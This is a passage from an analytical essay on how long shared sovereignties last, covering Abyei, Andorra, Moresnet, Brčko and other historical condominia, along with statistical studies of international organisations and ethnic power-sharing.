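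The surviving condominia are better described as uninhabited than as small or marginal. A river has no voters, conscripts or schools, and its owners usually want something from it that they can measure and split, such as the electricity from the Itaipu dam. Two governments cannot split a law in the same way, or a decision about which language a court should use.

As with Wald's two-area plane, the lack of inhabited condominia today could mean that states never tried them or that every attempt failed. The table shows that states did try to share inhabited territory, in Schleswig-Holstein, Samoa, Sudan, the New Hebrides, Togoland and Trieste, and that all of those attempts are over, so a lack of attempts is not the whole explanation. But only one of them ended in a war between the co-rulers, which is the kind of failure that matters most for the bargaining problem. The record is more encouraging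 about sharing something like a power grid than about sharing a government.

### Abyei in 2026

Among current cases, Abyei, on the border between Sudan and South Sudan, most resembles a contested prize. It has oil and, by one estimate, about 124,000 people. The 2005 peace agreement between Sudan's government and the southern rebels made it a special administrative area and called for a referendum on its final status, according to UNISFA, the United Nations force there. Residents were to choose between Sudan and the south. The vote was due in January 2011, but allAfrica's *Sudan-South Sudan* (2024) reports that disagreements over the process postponed it indefinitely. South Sudan became independent in July 2011, which left Abyei between two states.

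Joint ownership was never one of the options for Abyei. ABC Color's *La ONU prorroga por un año su misión en Abyei* (2026) describes both Sudan and South Sudan as claiming sovereignty over the area, so it does not qualify as a condominium.

The dispute sharpened in 2026, when South Sudan's election commission included Abyei in its map of 102 constituencies for a general election planned for December. In July, allAfrica's *Sudan Rejects Inclusion of Abyei in South Sudan's Electoral Constituencies* (2026) reported that Sudan's foreign ministry had called this a clear violation of the 2005 protocol on Abyei and of a 2011 agreement on its temporary administration. South Sudan's government defended the decision the same week, according to *South Sudan defends Abyei's participation in 2026 elections* (Atem, 2026).

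In September, fighting between the Ngok Dinka and Misseriya communities killed 26 people and wounded 82. Arab News' *Clashes kill 26 in disputed Sudan-South Sudan border region* reports the United Nations force's explanation that the killing of one man from each community earlier in the month had raised tensions. The fighting took place at Amiet market, according to Sow (2026) in *Abyei : 26 morts dans des affrontements entre Ngok Dinka et Misseriya*. An outbreak of violence in January 2024 was deadlier, killing 52 people, including two peacekeepers.

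In November the Security Council extended the force for another year, with a ceiling of 3,250 soldiers and 640 police. ABC Color reports that the Council also demanded the withdrawal of all unauthorised armed forces, including the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army in the civil war. A few days later, groups from northern Abyei petitioned the United Nations against the election plan. *Sudanese Groups Protest Abyei Election Plan* (Ncube, 2026) reports that the vote had been delayed until 11 February 2027.

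Abyei shows why survival is a poor measure of success. Sudan and South Sudan each claim the whole territory, and a peacekeeping force stands between the armed groups. Yet on a list of current condominia, Abyei counts as fifteen years of joint rule so far. If it belongs on the list at all, it should be recorded as an ongoing failure.

### Lessons from condominia that failed

Samuels draws lessons from each of the historical cases and tries to use them to design a better condominium. An argument from shared rule requires this kind of inference, and his article is useful here both for its case histories and as an example of how hard the inference is.

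Schleswig-Holstein is the clearest difficulty. Denmark ceded the duchies to Austria and Prussia in October 1864. In August 1865 the two powers agreed that Austria would administer Holstein and Prussia Schleswig, while both kept sovereignty over the whole. They were at war by the following summer. Samuels concludes that a shared ideology helps to maintain a condominium, because both monarchies were conservative and could resist new political movements together. But this was the shortest-lived arrangement he discusses at any length, and the shared ideology did not stop the two powers from fighting. He notes elsewhere that the arrangement was a placeholder until Prussia could take everything, which seems the better explanation.

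The way the powers divided the administration offers a more natural lesson. Each ran one duchy and had little need to consult the other. Samuels thinks this limited either power's ability to breach the agreement, but he also says it made monitoring hard and could work only between states that trusted each other. Given what happened, the second point deserves more weight.

He treats Samoa differently, calling it a "false condominium" because the agreement gave none of the three powers sovereignty. That is a fair reading of the Samoa Act, which was written before the arrangement collapsed, so he is not excluding Samoa simply because it failed. But he applies the rule unevenly. Canton and Enderbury fail the same test, since neither government gave up its separate claim, yet he counts them as a colonial condominium. By his own account, neither Prussia nor Belgium ever surrendered its original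 claim to Moresnet, so a rule strict enough to exclude Samoa might also exclude Moresnet, his best evidence that neighbours can share territory at all.

Although he disqualifies Samoa, he also concludes from it that three rulers can settle disputes by majority vote. The arrangement that used this rule lasted ten years.

He is wrong that the conventions of 1899 gave the United States control of the Samoan islands. The Tripartite Convention of that year divided them at the 171st meridian. Germany took the western islands, now the independent state of Samoa, and the United States took the eastern ones, which are still American Samoa. Britain withdrew in exchange for concessions elsewhere. He also wrongly writes that the whole territory of Trieste went back to Italy, although he has already explained that Yugoslavia had absorbed the southern zone. A settlement of 1954 left that zone with Yugoslavia.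 In both cases he describes a partition as an absorption, so a count of how joint sovereignties ended would be wrong if it relied on his article alone.

### Did neighbours share for a shorter time?

Samuels claims that frontier condominia, which border their rulers, generally lasted a shorter time than colonial ones, which lie far away. This is the one general claim he makes that his cases can test. Neighbours have to deal with border crossings, currencies and voting rights, while the rulers of a distant colony can more easily avoid each other.

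Among the frontier cases, Moresnet lasted 103 years on paper and about 98 in practice, Sakhalin lasted 20, and Schleswig-Holstein, if it counts as one (he calls it a mixture), lasted 2. Among the colonial cases, the New Hebrides lasted 74 years, Canton and Enderbury 40, and Samoa 10. The mean is 42 years for the frontier cases and 41 for the colonial ones, but the medians, 20 and 40, support his claim. Without the two doubtful cases, Schleswig-Holstein and Samoa, the mean is 62 years for the frontier cases and 57 for the colonial ones.

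There are only three cases on each side, so one long-lived mining village can reverse the result. His footnote further weakens the claim by citing Andorra as an excellent example, although two lords shared it for some seven centuries. Pheasant Island, a frontier case he does not discuss, would add another 170 years and is still shared. The mechanism he describes is plausible, but the durations don't establish it.

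Moresnet also complicates the idea that rivals share peacefully when the prize is worth little. Prussia and the Netherlands both wanted its zinc mine, and neither would give way, so in 1816 they agreed to run the district together. Two royal commissioners governed it, and neither state could change its French legal code without the other. The arrangement worked tolerably while the mine was valuable, but relations between the co-rulers were apparently worst after the zinc ran out. Around 1900 Prussia took a more aggressive stance, and critics accused it of obstructing the administration to force a settlement.

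### What the defence of condominium gets right

None of this refutes Samuels's main thesis, which is more modest than some of the lessons. "Nothing in the nature of a condominium preordains its failure", he writes, and he is right. This is the same weak conclusion as before, and Moresnet and the New Hebrides are enough to support it.

He also has a good reply to critics who cite the poor record. States have usually turned to condominium after every other solution had failed, so the difficulty of these cases would make the method look worse than it is. He adds that critics have blamed condominium for the troubles of mandates and trusteeships, which were different arrangements. Removing the five loose cases from the table raises the median lifetime sharply, which gives him some support.

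His third point is that awarding a territory to one side instead leaves a loser who may try to take it back. After the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, for example, an arbitration panel drew a border in 2002, and Ethiopia was rejecting the award when he wrote. A condominium that lasts thirty years may still be better than a border that starts another war in ten. Condominiums should be compared with what the same rivals would otherwise have done, but neither he nor his critics have the data to do that.

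Samuels quotes, but never quite answers, an objection from the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht, who thought that joint rule may be practicable only between states that already get on, and that such states can find a simpler solution. If he is right, most of the condominia that last were never needed. Moresnet is some evidence against this, because Prussia and the Netherlands could not agree on a border and still managed to govern together. So is the Gulf of Fonseca, where El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua share valuable fishing and mineral rights, though the sharing there came from court rulings rather than goodwill. A Central American court declared the gulf common property in 1917, and the International Court of Justice did so again in 1992. Samuels presents the gulf as proof that states can share resources without protracted conflict, but he says in a footnote that the matter was resolved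 only after protracted legal action.

Samuels's design for a model condominium has another weakness. He takes its principles from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that manage pastures, forests and irrigation channels in common. She derived eight principles, including clear boundaries, monitoring and graduated penalties, and Samuels supports them with the four long-lasting systems among her cases. Ostrom also examined systems that failed, but he leaves those out, so his readers face the same problem as with the joint commissions.

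He then recommends trying the model on the Kuril Islands, which Russia and Japan dispute. He says the two countries' earlier joint rule over Sakhalin suggests that both are willing to share. But the two governments gave up that arrangement after twenty years and traded islands so that neither had to share.

### Proposals that states refused

A table of condominia omits cases in which the parties considered joint rule and chose something else. These cases are evidence about when parties choose to share, but they are not failures of joint rule.

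Samuels lists six recent disputes in which someone had proposed a condominium: Gibraltar, Brčko, the West Bank and Gaza, the Caspian Sea, the Barents Sea and the Orange River. By his account, only the proposal for Brčko received serious attention, and an arbitration tribunal decided that dispute. Norway and Russia have since divided the disputed part of the Barents Sea between them. In 1984 the New Ireland Forum, a body of Irish nationalist parties, suggested joint British and Irish authority over Northern Ireland as one possible settlement, but the British government dismissed the idea.

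Britain and Spain were discussing joint sovereignty over Gibraltar in 2001, but the main obstacle was the Gibraltarians, who rejected the idea almost unanimously in a referendum the next year. This may help explain why the surviving condominia have no residents. Two governments can share a river if they both agree, but to share a town they may also need the consent of the people who live there.

In the talks of 1983–84, Britain proposed an arrangement for Hong Kong that loosely resembled joint rule, with China holding sovereignty and Britain keeping the administration. China refused, and Britain agreed to hand over everything in 1997. The Chinese government had reason to be wary of such a split. In 1878 the great powers had let Austria-Hungary occupy and administer Bosnia, and a later agreement confirmed that the Ottoman sultan remained sovereign, but Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in 1908.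 A government that runs a territory day to day is well placed to take sovereignty over it, and the same danger arises at each handover when control rotates.

Hans Island is the most surprising case of states declining to share sovereignty. It is a bare, uninhabited rock of about one square kilometre between Greenland and Canada's Ellesmere Island. Canada and Denmark disputed it amicably for decades, and by 2012 they were close to declaring it a condominium. It seemed an ideal candidate because the two countries were allies and had almost nothing to lose. In June 2022 they divided it down the middle instead. France and Spain chose to share Pheasant Island, where the stakes were also low. Low stakes may make sharing easier, but they also make it easier to agree on a border, so they do not predict which the parties will choose.

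## Shared lordships with and without a higher authority

The modern condominia that have ended lasted a median of 28 years. Several older arrangements lasted for centuries, and many of these were inside the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union of princes and cities that covered much of central Europe until 1806. Shared rule may have lasted there because a higher authority could settle the co-rulers' disputes. If so, the older cases are evidence about AI agents that answer to an operator, but little evidence about agents that answer to nobody.

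A single case of shared rule that lasted without a higher authority would refute the claim that shared rule needs such an authority to last. It is much harder to test whether a higher authority makes shared rule more likely to last, because that requires comparing success rates with and without one.

### Going to court in the Holy Roman Empire

Some of the Empire's many condominia arose when branches of a princely family inherited land in common. Others arose when knights and counts mortgaged part of their rights, often to the emperor. In 1495 the Empire banned feuds among its members and set up the Imperial Chamber Court to settle their disputes instead. If one co-ruler kept all of a shared toll, for example, the other could sue there or petition the emperor, whose own council in Vienna also heard cases.

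The court could order the partner to stop while the case continued. It had no troops, so it relied on neighbouring princes to enforce its judgments, and some cases lasted decades. Even a slow court may keep the peace, because a co-ruler with a lawsuit pending has something to lose by fighting. But the emperor was not always neutral, because he was himself a co-ruler wherever he had taken a share of a territory as security for a loan.

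Maastricht, now in the Netherlands, had two lords, the prince-bishop of Liège and the duke of Brabant. A charter of 1284 set out the rights of each. Each lord had his own court in the town, and residents belonged to one lord or the other according to their mother's allegiance. Commissioners from both sides came to hear final appeals. The imperial courts seem to have mattered less here than elsewhere, because an emperor had exempted Brabant's subjects from outside courts in 1349.

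In 1632 the Dutch Republic captured Maastricht and took over Brabant's share. The Dutch were leaving the Empire, and the other European powers recognised their independence in 1648, so the two co-rulers no longer had a common superior. They still shared the town until a French revolutionary army took it in 1794, which is evidence against the view that the Empire held the arrangement together. Maastricht was also valuable, as one of the main fortresses on the river Meuse. But although the two lords shared the courts and the town government, the Dutch alone garrisoned the fortress, which was the main military asset.

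In 1420, the cities of Hamburg and Lübeck took Bergedorf, a small town near Hamburg, and its farmland along the Elbe from the duke of Saxe-Lauenburg. They held it jointly, at first taking turns to appoint the bailiff who ran it. Both were trading cities that wanted a safe road between them. They shared Bergedorf for 447 years, until Lübeck sold its half to Hamburg at the start of 1868. The sale fits Fearon's suggestion that states could settle disputes by paying each other.

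### The Swiss common bailiwicks

The Swiss cantons conquered several districts together and governed them as common bailiwicks. The first were in the Aargau, which they took from the Habsburgs in 1415, and Thurgau followed in 1460. The ruling cantons took turns appointing a bailiff, usually for two years. When seven cantons ruled Thurgau, each supplied the bailiff for two years in every fourteen. The bailiff had to present his accounts each year to envoys from all the ruling cantons, who also heard appeals against him. This limited what a canton could gain from its turn, because the others could inspect the accounts before the turn ended.

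It is unclear whether the cantons had a higher authority. They belonged to a confederation, but its assembly consisted of their own envoys and had no army. After a war in 1499 they no longer obeyed the imperial courts either. When the cantons split between Catholics and Protestants, nobody could stop them from fighting. They went to war with each other four times between 1529 and 1712, though the first war ended without a battle. Religion in the common bailiwicks was one of the main things they fought about.

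Joint rule survived all four wars, so co-rulers can evidently fight each other without giving it up. After their victory in 1712, Zürich and Bern pushed the defeated Catholic cantons out of the most valuable bailiwicks but went on sharing the others with them. French troops invaded Switzerland in 1798 and ended the system, 383 years after it began.

French armies ended joint rule in Maastricht and Switzerland within four years of each other. In 1794 France also annexed Nennig, a village on the Moselle that three rulers had shared. These endings are no more evidence against sharing than decolonisation was in the New Hebrides, because France also absorbed neighbouring territories with a single ruler, including the bishopric of Liège itself.

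### Andorra from 1278 to 1993

In 1278 the bishop of Urgell, in Catalonia, and the count of Foix, on the French side of the Pyrenees, accepted an arbitral award that ended nearly a century of conflict. Only three of its twelve clauses dealt with Andorra, according to Alto's *Historian* (2025), a report of a lecture by the Andorran historian Albert Villaró. The two lords' bailiffs were to administer justice jointly. The bishop and the count could collect a tax in alternate years, the bishop up to a fixed sum and the count without limit. Each could raise soldiers in Andorra's valleys, but neither could use them against the other.

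Only the tax rotated, much as only the policing rotates on Pheasant Island. The clause about soldiers kept either lord from using the valleys to overpower the other.

Villaró identifies six mediators: one who acted for the pope, two who acted for the count, the bishop's brother, and two royal judges. The count had also recently made peace with the king of Aragon. So powerful outsiders helped make the bargain, but they left no standing court to enforce it.

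The count's rights later passed to the kings of France. *Moments perillosos pel manteniment de la jurisdicció d'Andorra* (Bascompte, 2023) dates the county's incorporation into the French crown to 1589, with a decree of annexation in 1607. From then on, one of Andorra's co-lords was among the strongest rulers in Europe and had no superior. The two lords do not seem to have had a fixed procedure for settling disagreements, yet the arrangement lasted another four centuries.

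*Alguns moments crítics de la història d'Andorra* (Villaró 2023) lists eighteen threats to Andorra between 1396 and 1952, and in two of them one of its two lords dropped out. During a war between France and Spain, the bishop was expelled from his see for siding with the Spanish king, and the French king ruled Andorra alone from 1642 to 1652. In August 1793, Andorran delegates went to Foix to deliver the tax as usual, but the revolutionary committee there sent them home with the money and told them they were free of all feudal dues. Andorra's leaders did not want this freedom because they expected the country to disappear if it had only one lord. They lobbied until Napoleon restored the French co-lordship in 1806.

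Joint rule lasted 364 years if the first break counts as its end, or 715 years if both breaks are ignored. Both are long periods, but how the breaks are coded changes the figure by 351 years.

### Was the explanation of Andorra's survival tested?

In *Edification from the Andorran Model*, Perkins (2014) tries to explain why Andorra has remained a condominium for "over eight centuries", and is optimistic about condominia as a solution to other disputes. If the count starts with the award of 1278, the condominium was only 736 years old in 2014. According to the abstract, Perkins also surveys condominia throughout history, which could have supplied failures for comparison. But in the abstract, Perkins asks only why Andorra's condominium survived and does not mention testing the explanation against an arrangement that collapsed.

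Villaró's own explanation is that the lords were evenly matched, since the pope backed the bishop and the count was growing stronger. If one side had been dominant, he argues, it would probably have absorbed the valleys. He also says that churchmen and nobles often settled disputes by similar arbitration, and that most of the resulting arrangements disappeared with the old regime. Checking whether the lords in the arrangements that disappeared were less evenly matched could test his explanation, but Alto reports no such comparison.

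Bascompte describes some neighbours of Andorra that lost their independence, and they are more informative than another account of Andorra. Pallars Sobirà, a county next to Andorra, was similarly poor and isolated. King Ferdinand of Aragon ordered its conquest in 1484, and his commander had completed it by 1488. So poverty and mountains were not enough to keep a territory independent.

The lands that each of Andorra's lords held alone are an even better comparison. The bishop lost his lordship over his other territories when Spain abolished feudalism between 1811 and 1837, but he kept Andorra. In 1512, Ferdinand confiscated both Andorra and the viscounty of Castellbó, which also belonged to the house of Foix. Castellbó returned permanently to the Crown of Aragon in 1537, but Andorra did not. In both cases, the shared lordship outlasted the ones held by a single lord.

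This suggests that sharing protected Andorra, because whoever annexed it would have had to deal with the other lord. In 1821, for example, the Spanish government announced plans to incorporate the valleys, and the French ambassador in Madrid held the government back. But there are only two comparisons, and the territories differed in other ways. The comparisons also explain why neither neighbour annexed Andorra, which is slightly different from why its lords kept their agreement. Bascompte himself attributes the survival of Europe's smallest states to will, chance and historical coincidence.

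Andorra's 1993 constitution changed who was sovereign. Its preamble says the Andorran people act "in the exercise of their own sovereignty" (*Constitution of Andorra*, University of Minnesota copy). The bishop and the French president remain joint heads of state, but they no longer share sovereignty over the territory. Samuels quotes the articles that give them equal powers, derived from the constitution. The change may have been less abrupt than it looks, since *Moments delicats en la sobirania d'Andorra als segles XVIII, XIX i XX* notes that scholars disagree about when Andorra's own sovereignty began.

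Samuels also doubts that Andorra was ever strictly a condominium, because the bishop held his share personally and never passed it to Spain. This hardly matters for the bargaining problem, since two parties with separate interests still had to share one territory.

### Brčko since 2000

The peace talks at Dayton in 1995 ended the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina and divided the country into two self-governing entities, the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina and Republika Srpska. The parties postponed a decision on who would control the town of Brčko. Samuels describes this as the one issue they explicitly left open, and says it alone threatened to derail the talks. Brčko lies where the western and eastern parts of Republika Srpska meet, so whoever held it could connect or separate them.

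The parties sent the question to a tribunal. Each entity appointed one arbitrator, and the president of the International Court of Justice chose the third, the American lawyer Roberts Owen, who could decide alone if the three failed to agree. The final award, in March 1999, made the whole pre-war municipality a district that belongs to both entities and required each to hand its powers there to a single district government. The district came into being on 8 March 2000 and replaced three wartime administrations.

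The two entities are unusual co-rulers because they own the district together but neither governs it. An international supervisor could overrule local officials for the district's first twelve years, until he suspended his work in 2012. The tribunal could also give the whole district to one entity if the other seriously obstructed the award.

A penalty like this can work even if nobody is sure it will be used. Suppose that honest sharing is worth 50 to each entity, and that an entity that obstructs the award gets 80 if it escapes punishment and nothing if it doesn't. Obstruction is the better choice only if the chance of punishment is below 37.5 per cent, because 80 × (1 − 0.375) = 50. But the threat has to come from somebody stronger than the entities, and Brčko has never had to manage without such a power. It has also lasted only 26 years.

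### Cyprus from 688 to 965

Cyprus looks like the opposite case. In 688 the Byzantine emperor Justinian II and the caliph Abd al-Malik agreed to divide the island's tax revenue equally. Their empires were the two strongest powers in the region, and neither had a superior. They kept fighting on the mainland for most of the next three centuries, but the arrangement on Cyprus lasted until 965, when Byzantium took the whole island.

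Historians disagree about whether this was joint rule. The treaty is lost, and the main chronicles that describe it date from more than a century later. They report a division of revenue, but there is little sign of joint governors or courts. On one reading, the Cypriots were a neutral people who largely ran their own affairs and paid tribute to both sides. In the late eighth century, Muslim jurists debated whether the Cypriots had broken their covenant with the caliphate, a question that makes more sense if the islanders were party to an agreement than if they were ordinary subjects.

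The island was also not always safe from its two neighbours. Justinian moved many Cypriots to the mainland within a few years of the treaty, an Arab fleet carried off thousands of captives in 806, and later in the ninth century Byzantium governed the island alone for about seven years.

If Cyprus was under joint rule, two bitter enemies shared a large island for a long time without a higher authority, which refutes the claim that long-lived sharing needs one. If it was neutral, the two powers shared an income and left most of the governing to somebody else. That arrangement would still be remarkable, but it would be more like Itaipu than a joint government.

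Samuels gives an even older example, an arrangement between Egypt and the Hittites in the thirteenth century BC. He concedes that its exact area and features are unknown, so it can't settle the question either.

The claim that shared lordships need a higher authority fails even without Cyprus. Moresnet lasted about a century with no court above Prussia and its neighbour, and Andorra and Maastricht each continued for a long time after one co-ruler had stopped answering to a higher authority. But Andorra and Maastricht were both already three centuries old by then, and survival analysis leaves such late entrants out of its estimate for the early years. They show that an old arrangement can outlast its higher authority, but not whether a new one could have started without outside help.

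### Bergedorf after the Empire

Bergedorf should be a useful test, because Hamburg and Lübeck went on sharing the town until 1868, long after the Empire dissolved in 1806. If the arrangement had depended on the imperial courts, it ought to have weakened after they were gone.

But other authorities replaced the Empire almost at once. It ended on 6 August 1806, and French troops had occupied both cities by late November. France then annexed them. They regained their independence in the wars against Napoleon, and in 1815 they joined the German Confederation, whose members promised not to make war on each other and to submit their disputes to the Confederation. If mediation failed, the supreme court of a member state would decide. From 1820 the two cities also shared a supreme court, which they had set up with Bremen and Frankfurt.

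Bergedorf's rulers had no one above them for a few months of 1806, and perhaps for another year or two around the fall of Napoleon. This shows that their arrangement didn't depend on the Empire in particular, but it is almost no evidence about whether the arrangement needed some higher authority.

Samuels accepts that every territory needs some ultimate authority, but argues that the co-rulers can create one themselves by choosing a governor or setting up an independent court. The shared supreme court supports this argument, and Maastricht's commissioners partly filled the same role. Such a court cannot punish its founders, though, so it helps most when both want a ruling.

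The German Confederation also stood above Austria and Prussia when they shared Schleswig-Holstein. Austria referred the future of the duchies to the Confederation's assembly on 1 June 1866. Prussia called this a breach of their agreement and sent troops into Holstein. The assembly voted to mobilise against Prussia, which declared the Confederation dissolved and won the war within weeks. Hamburg and Lübeck were sharing nearby Bergedorf peacefully that same summer.

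The two pairs of rulers were under the same higher authority at the same time, but their results were opposite. Prussia could defy the Confederation, whereas Hamburg and Lübeck could not have. The two cities also had far less to fight over. An authority that can restrain two trading cities may be unable to restrain a great power, because its effectiveness depends on the strength of the parties beneath it.

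### Which causes can the cases separate?

The table combines the old and modern cases. "Large" means more than 1,000 square kilometres. "High" value means that the co-rulers fought or threatened to fight each other over the territory, or that it held a mine, a fortress or oil that both wanted. These ratings are rough, and a historian could reasonably change several of them.

| Territory | Higher authority | Size | Value | Years |
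|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maastricht | Emperor until 1632, then none | Small | High | 510 |
| Bergedorf | Empire, later German Confederation | Small | Low | 447 |
| Brčko | Tribunal and supervisor | Small | High | 26, still running |
| Andorra | Pope and king of Aragon at the founding, later none | Small | High, later low | 715, with two breaks |
| Swiss bailiwicks | Assembly of the co-rulers | Large in total | High | 383 |
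| Schleswig-Holstein | German Confederation, too weak | Large | High | 2 |
| Saudi–Kuwaiti zone | Britain at the founding | Large | High | 48 |
| Cyprus | None | Large | High | 277 |
| Pheasant Island | None | Small | Low | 170, still running |
| Moresnet | None | Small | High | 103 |
| Canton and Enderbury | None | Small | Low | 40 |
| Trieste | None in practice | Small | High | 7 |
| New Hebrides | None | Large | Low | 74 |
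| Sudan | None | Large | High | 57 |
| Oregon | None | Large | High | 28 |
| Sakhalin | None | Large | Low | 20 |
| Samoa | None | Large | High | 10 |
| Togoland | None | Large | Low | 2 |

No large territory in the table, of high or low value, had a lasting authority above it that could overrule its rulers. Friesland, which is not in the table, comes closest. Emperor Frederick Barbarossa had the count of Holland and the bishop of Utrecht share it from 1165, but for much of that time the Frisians governed themselves and largely ignored both rulers.

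The entries also include no territory that had a strong higher authority and failed within fifty years. This might be because such authorities worked well, or it might only be survivorship bias. The modern entries include known failures, while the old ones were included mainly because they lasted long enough to become famous, so comparing the two groups would make higher authority look effective even if it had no effect.

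Even without this problem, a fair comparison would have to be with other small territories, because the territories with a strong authority are all small. All three small territories that had some higher authority when they began, Maastricht, Bergedorf and Andorra, lasted fifty years. Of the four without one, two lasted that long (Pheasant Island and Moresnet) and two did not (Trieste, and the shared territory of Canton and Enderbury).

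If a higher authority made no difference, all three territories with one would be among the five successes in the set of seven by chance 10 times in 35, or 29 per cent of the time. Leaving out Canton and Enderbury, which ended through decolonisation rather than a quarrel, raises the figure to 50 per cent, so the pattern is weak evidence that authority matters. Comparing only territories of similar value leaves even less to go on. Among small territories of low value, for instance, only Bergedorf had an authority throughout, and its rulers were also allies who wanted the same road kept open, so we cannot tell which of these facts mattered.

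More cases from the Empire would help, and historians may be able to find them in its court records. Those records would probably overstate how often shared lordships failed, because co-rulers who quarrelled went to court and left more files than those who got on. Famous cases understate the failure rate, so the true rate should lie somewhere between the two estimates.

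## Statistical studies that count the failures of shared institutions

Nobody has a complete list of shared lordships, so their failure rate is uncertain. Political scientists have compiled much more complete lists of organisations that several states run together and of governments in which several ethnic groups hold power. Neither arrangement is co-sovereignty over a territory, but both lists include failures.

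### How many international organisations have ended

The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni looked for every intergovernmental organisation founded between 1815 and 2005 and recorded whether it still existed in 2015. She included only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. She found 561, of which 218 (39 per cent) had ended.

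An earlier dataset, from the Correlates of War project, recorded 178 deaths among 528 organisations, or 34 per cent. The gap arises partly because her records run ten years longer. An organisation founded in 2004 was tracked for one year in the earlier records and for eleven in hers. The gap also arises because she dropped twelve entries that did not fit the definition and added 43 that the earlier list had missed.

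The definition of a death makes a bigger difference. She distinguished five kinds:

| How the organisation ended | Number |
|---|---|
| A successor with a different membership or mandate replaced it | 61 |
| Its members dissolved it | 58 |
| It did nothing for more than ten years | 48 |
| It merged with another organisation | 40 |
| Its founding treaty expired | 4 |

This breakdown covers 211 of the 218 deaths. Of those 211, 101 were replacements or mergers. States had not given up on cooperating when, for example, the United Nations replaced the League of Nations. If only the other 110 deaths count, about 20 per cent of the organisations failed. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) starts from a newer version of the Correlates of War data and does not count replaced or merged bodies as dead. It finds 140 deaths among 534 organisations, or 26 per cent.

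The lower figures are the better guide to whether partners went on sharing, though they may slightly understate how often sharing ended. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that states sometimes replace an organisation to bypass a member that blocks reform, and that member might not agree that the sharing had continued.

### Young organisations and bad decades

The organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average. This average leaves out the 343 that were still running, so it is not the life expectancy of a new organisation. A safer measure is the share of all the organisations that ended within twenty years of their founding, which was about a fifth. That share is a little low, because the newest organisations had existed for only ten years at the time of the count.

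The risk of ending was highest in the first thirty years and levelled off at about fifty years. Organisations may grow stronger as their staff learn the work and their members adapt to the rules, but the risk would also fall if none of them did. In the earlier mixture, fragile arrangements last 5 years on average and robust ones last 200, and each has a constant yearly risk of ending. When they are new, the average risk is about 10 per cent a year. Twenty years later nearly all the fragile ones have gone, and the average risk is below 1 per cent, although no single arrangement has become safer. Partners who have shared something for twenty years can therefore be more confident that it will last, even though those years may not have strengthened it.

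Deaths were also clustered in time. In the 1940s, 29 per cent of existing organisations ended, compared with 5 per cent in the 1980s and 18 per cent in the 1990s. A forecast for the 1990s based on the 1980s rate would have been far too low. Because one war can end many organisations at once, the 561 cases contain much less information than 561 independent trials would.

### What the longer-lived organisations had in common

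Because Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's list includes organisations that ended, she could compare them with the survivors, as Geddes did with fast- and slow-growing economies. She used proportional hazards analysis, which compares each organisation that ends with all the others running at that moment, and estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the risk of ending.

European regional organisations ended at about seven times the rate of global ones. Technical organisations, such as those that set postal or telegraph standards, had some of the lowest risks of ending. Security organisations had the highest, though this result is statistically reliable only if replaced and merged bodies count as survivors. Organisations with many members lasted longer, but this could be because successful organisations attract members and failing ones lose them.

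Dijkstra and Debre find a similar pattern. They call an organisation major if it had at least half of all states as members at some point, strong powers over its members, or at least fifty staff. Of the 153 major organisations, 16 had died (10 per cent), compared with 124 of the 381 minor ones (33 per cent). Checking the borderline cases by hand raised the number of dead major organisations to 21. The membership test slightly exaggerates the contrast, because an organisation that dies early has less time to recruit half of all states.

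Their data also bear on whether co-rulers need a higher authority. They classify 45 organisations as highly institutionalised, meaning they could mediate, arbitrate or judge disputes, or coerce their members by other means. Six of the 45 (13 per cent) had died, compared with 27 per cent of the rest. This fits Samuels's view that co-rulers can create a court of their own. But states that already trust each other are probably more willing to set up a court, so the courts may not explain the lower death rate.

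The organisations closest to joint rule were the commissions that ran the Rhine and the lower Danube. The Danube commission, founded in 1856, had its own ships, police and courts, and funded itself with dues from shipping. Of the 47 organisations that existed just before the First World War, 16 had ceased to exist by 1929. European regional bodies fared worst, and only three of them survived, including both river commissions.

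The Rhine and Danube commissions both count as survivors of the First World War, but their survival is weak evidence that sharing a river can withstand a world war. The victors removed Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey from the Danube commission. They also moved the Rhine commission's headquarters from Mannheim, in Germany, to Strasbourg, which France had just recovered. Sharing the Danube had failed for the four expelled states, and no count of dead organisations includes that failure.

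Many surviving organisations also do very little. Julia Gray (2018), whose results Dijkstra and Debre summarise, found that only half of international economic organisations were functioning. The rest were dead or were what she calls zombies, which carry on without making progress towards their goals.

The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of five North African states with a rotating presidency, stopped meeting in 1994, when Libya refused to take its turn. This is the opposite of the danger in the throne example, where a prince might refuse to leave. Gray treats the union as having resumed activity in 2012. Dijkstra and Debre list it as dead because it has not met since 2007, although its secretariat still operates.

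### Which groups do governments share power with?

Research on civil war compares rivals who shared power with similar rivals who did not, a comparison that a death rate does not provide. For many countries, researchers have recorded which ethnic groups held power in the central government, which did not, and whether each group later took up arms. These records largely remove the snapshot and recording filters, so the main remaining problem is selection into sharing.

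Wucherpfennig's *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* describes two ways this selection could work. A government may bring in the groups it fears most in order to placate them, so that power is shared where peace is hardest to keep. Or it may keep dangerous groups out, because a minister with a private following is well placed to stage a coup, so that power is shared where peace is easier to keep.

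### A natural experiment from two empires

To get round this problem, Wucherpfennig, Hunziker and Cederman (2016), in *Who Inherits the State?*, used differences in how Britain and France had run their empires. These differences had put certain groups into government regardless of how likely they were to fight.

Britain usually governed inland peoples through their traditional rulers, while France tended to appoint local agents for their loyalty and to concentrate power in the colonial centre. As a result, peoples far from the coast in British colonies often still had leaders at independence who could bargain for a place in the new government, while those in French colonies mostly did not. Distance from the coast therefore reduced a group's chances of inclusion less in former British colonies than in former French ones.

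The following invented figures show how this difference reveals the effect of inclusion.

| | Coastal groups | Inland groups |
|---|---|---|
| British colonies: share in government at independence | 60% | 50% |
| French colonies: share in government at independence | 60% | 20% |
| British colonies: share later in civil war | 10% | 13% |
| French colonies: share later in civil war | 10% | 19% |

Inland groups are 10 percentage points less likely than coastal groups to be in government in the British colonies and 40 points less likely in the French ones, a difference of 30 points. Civil war is 3 points more common inland in the British colonies and 9 points more common in the French ones, a difference of 6 points. If the difference in inclusion is the only reason for the difference in war, then inclusion cuts a group's chance of war by 6/30, or 20 percentage points.

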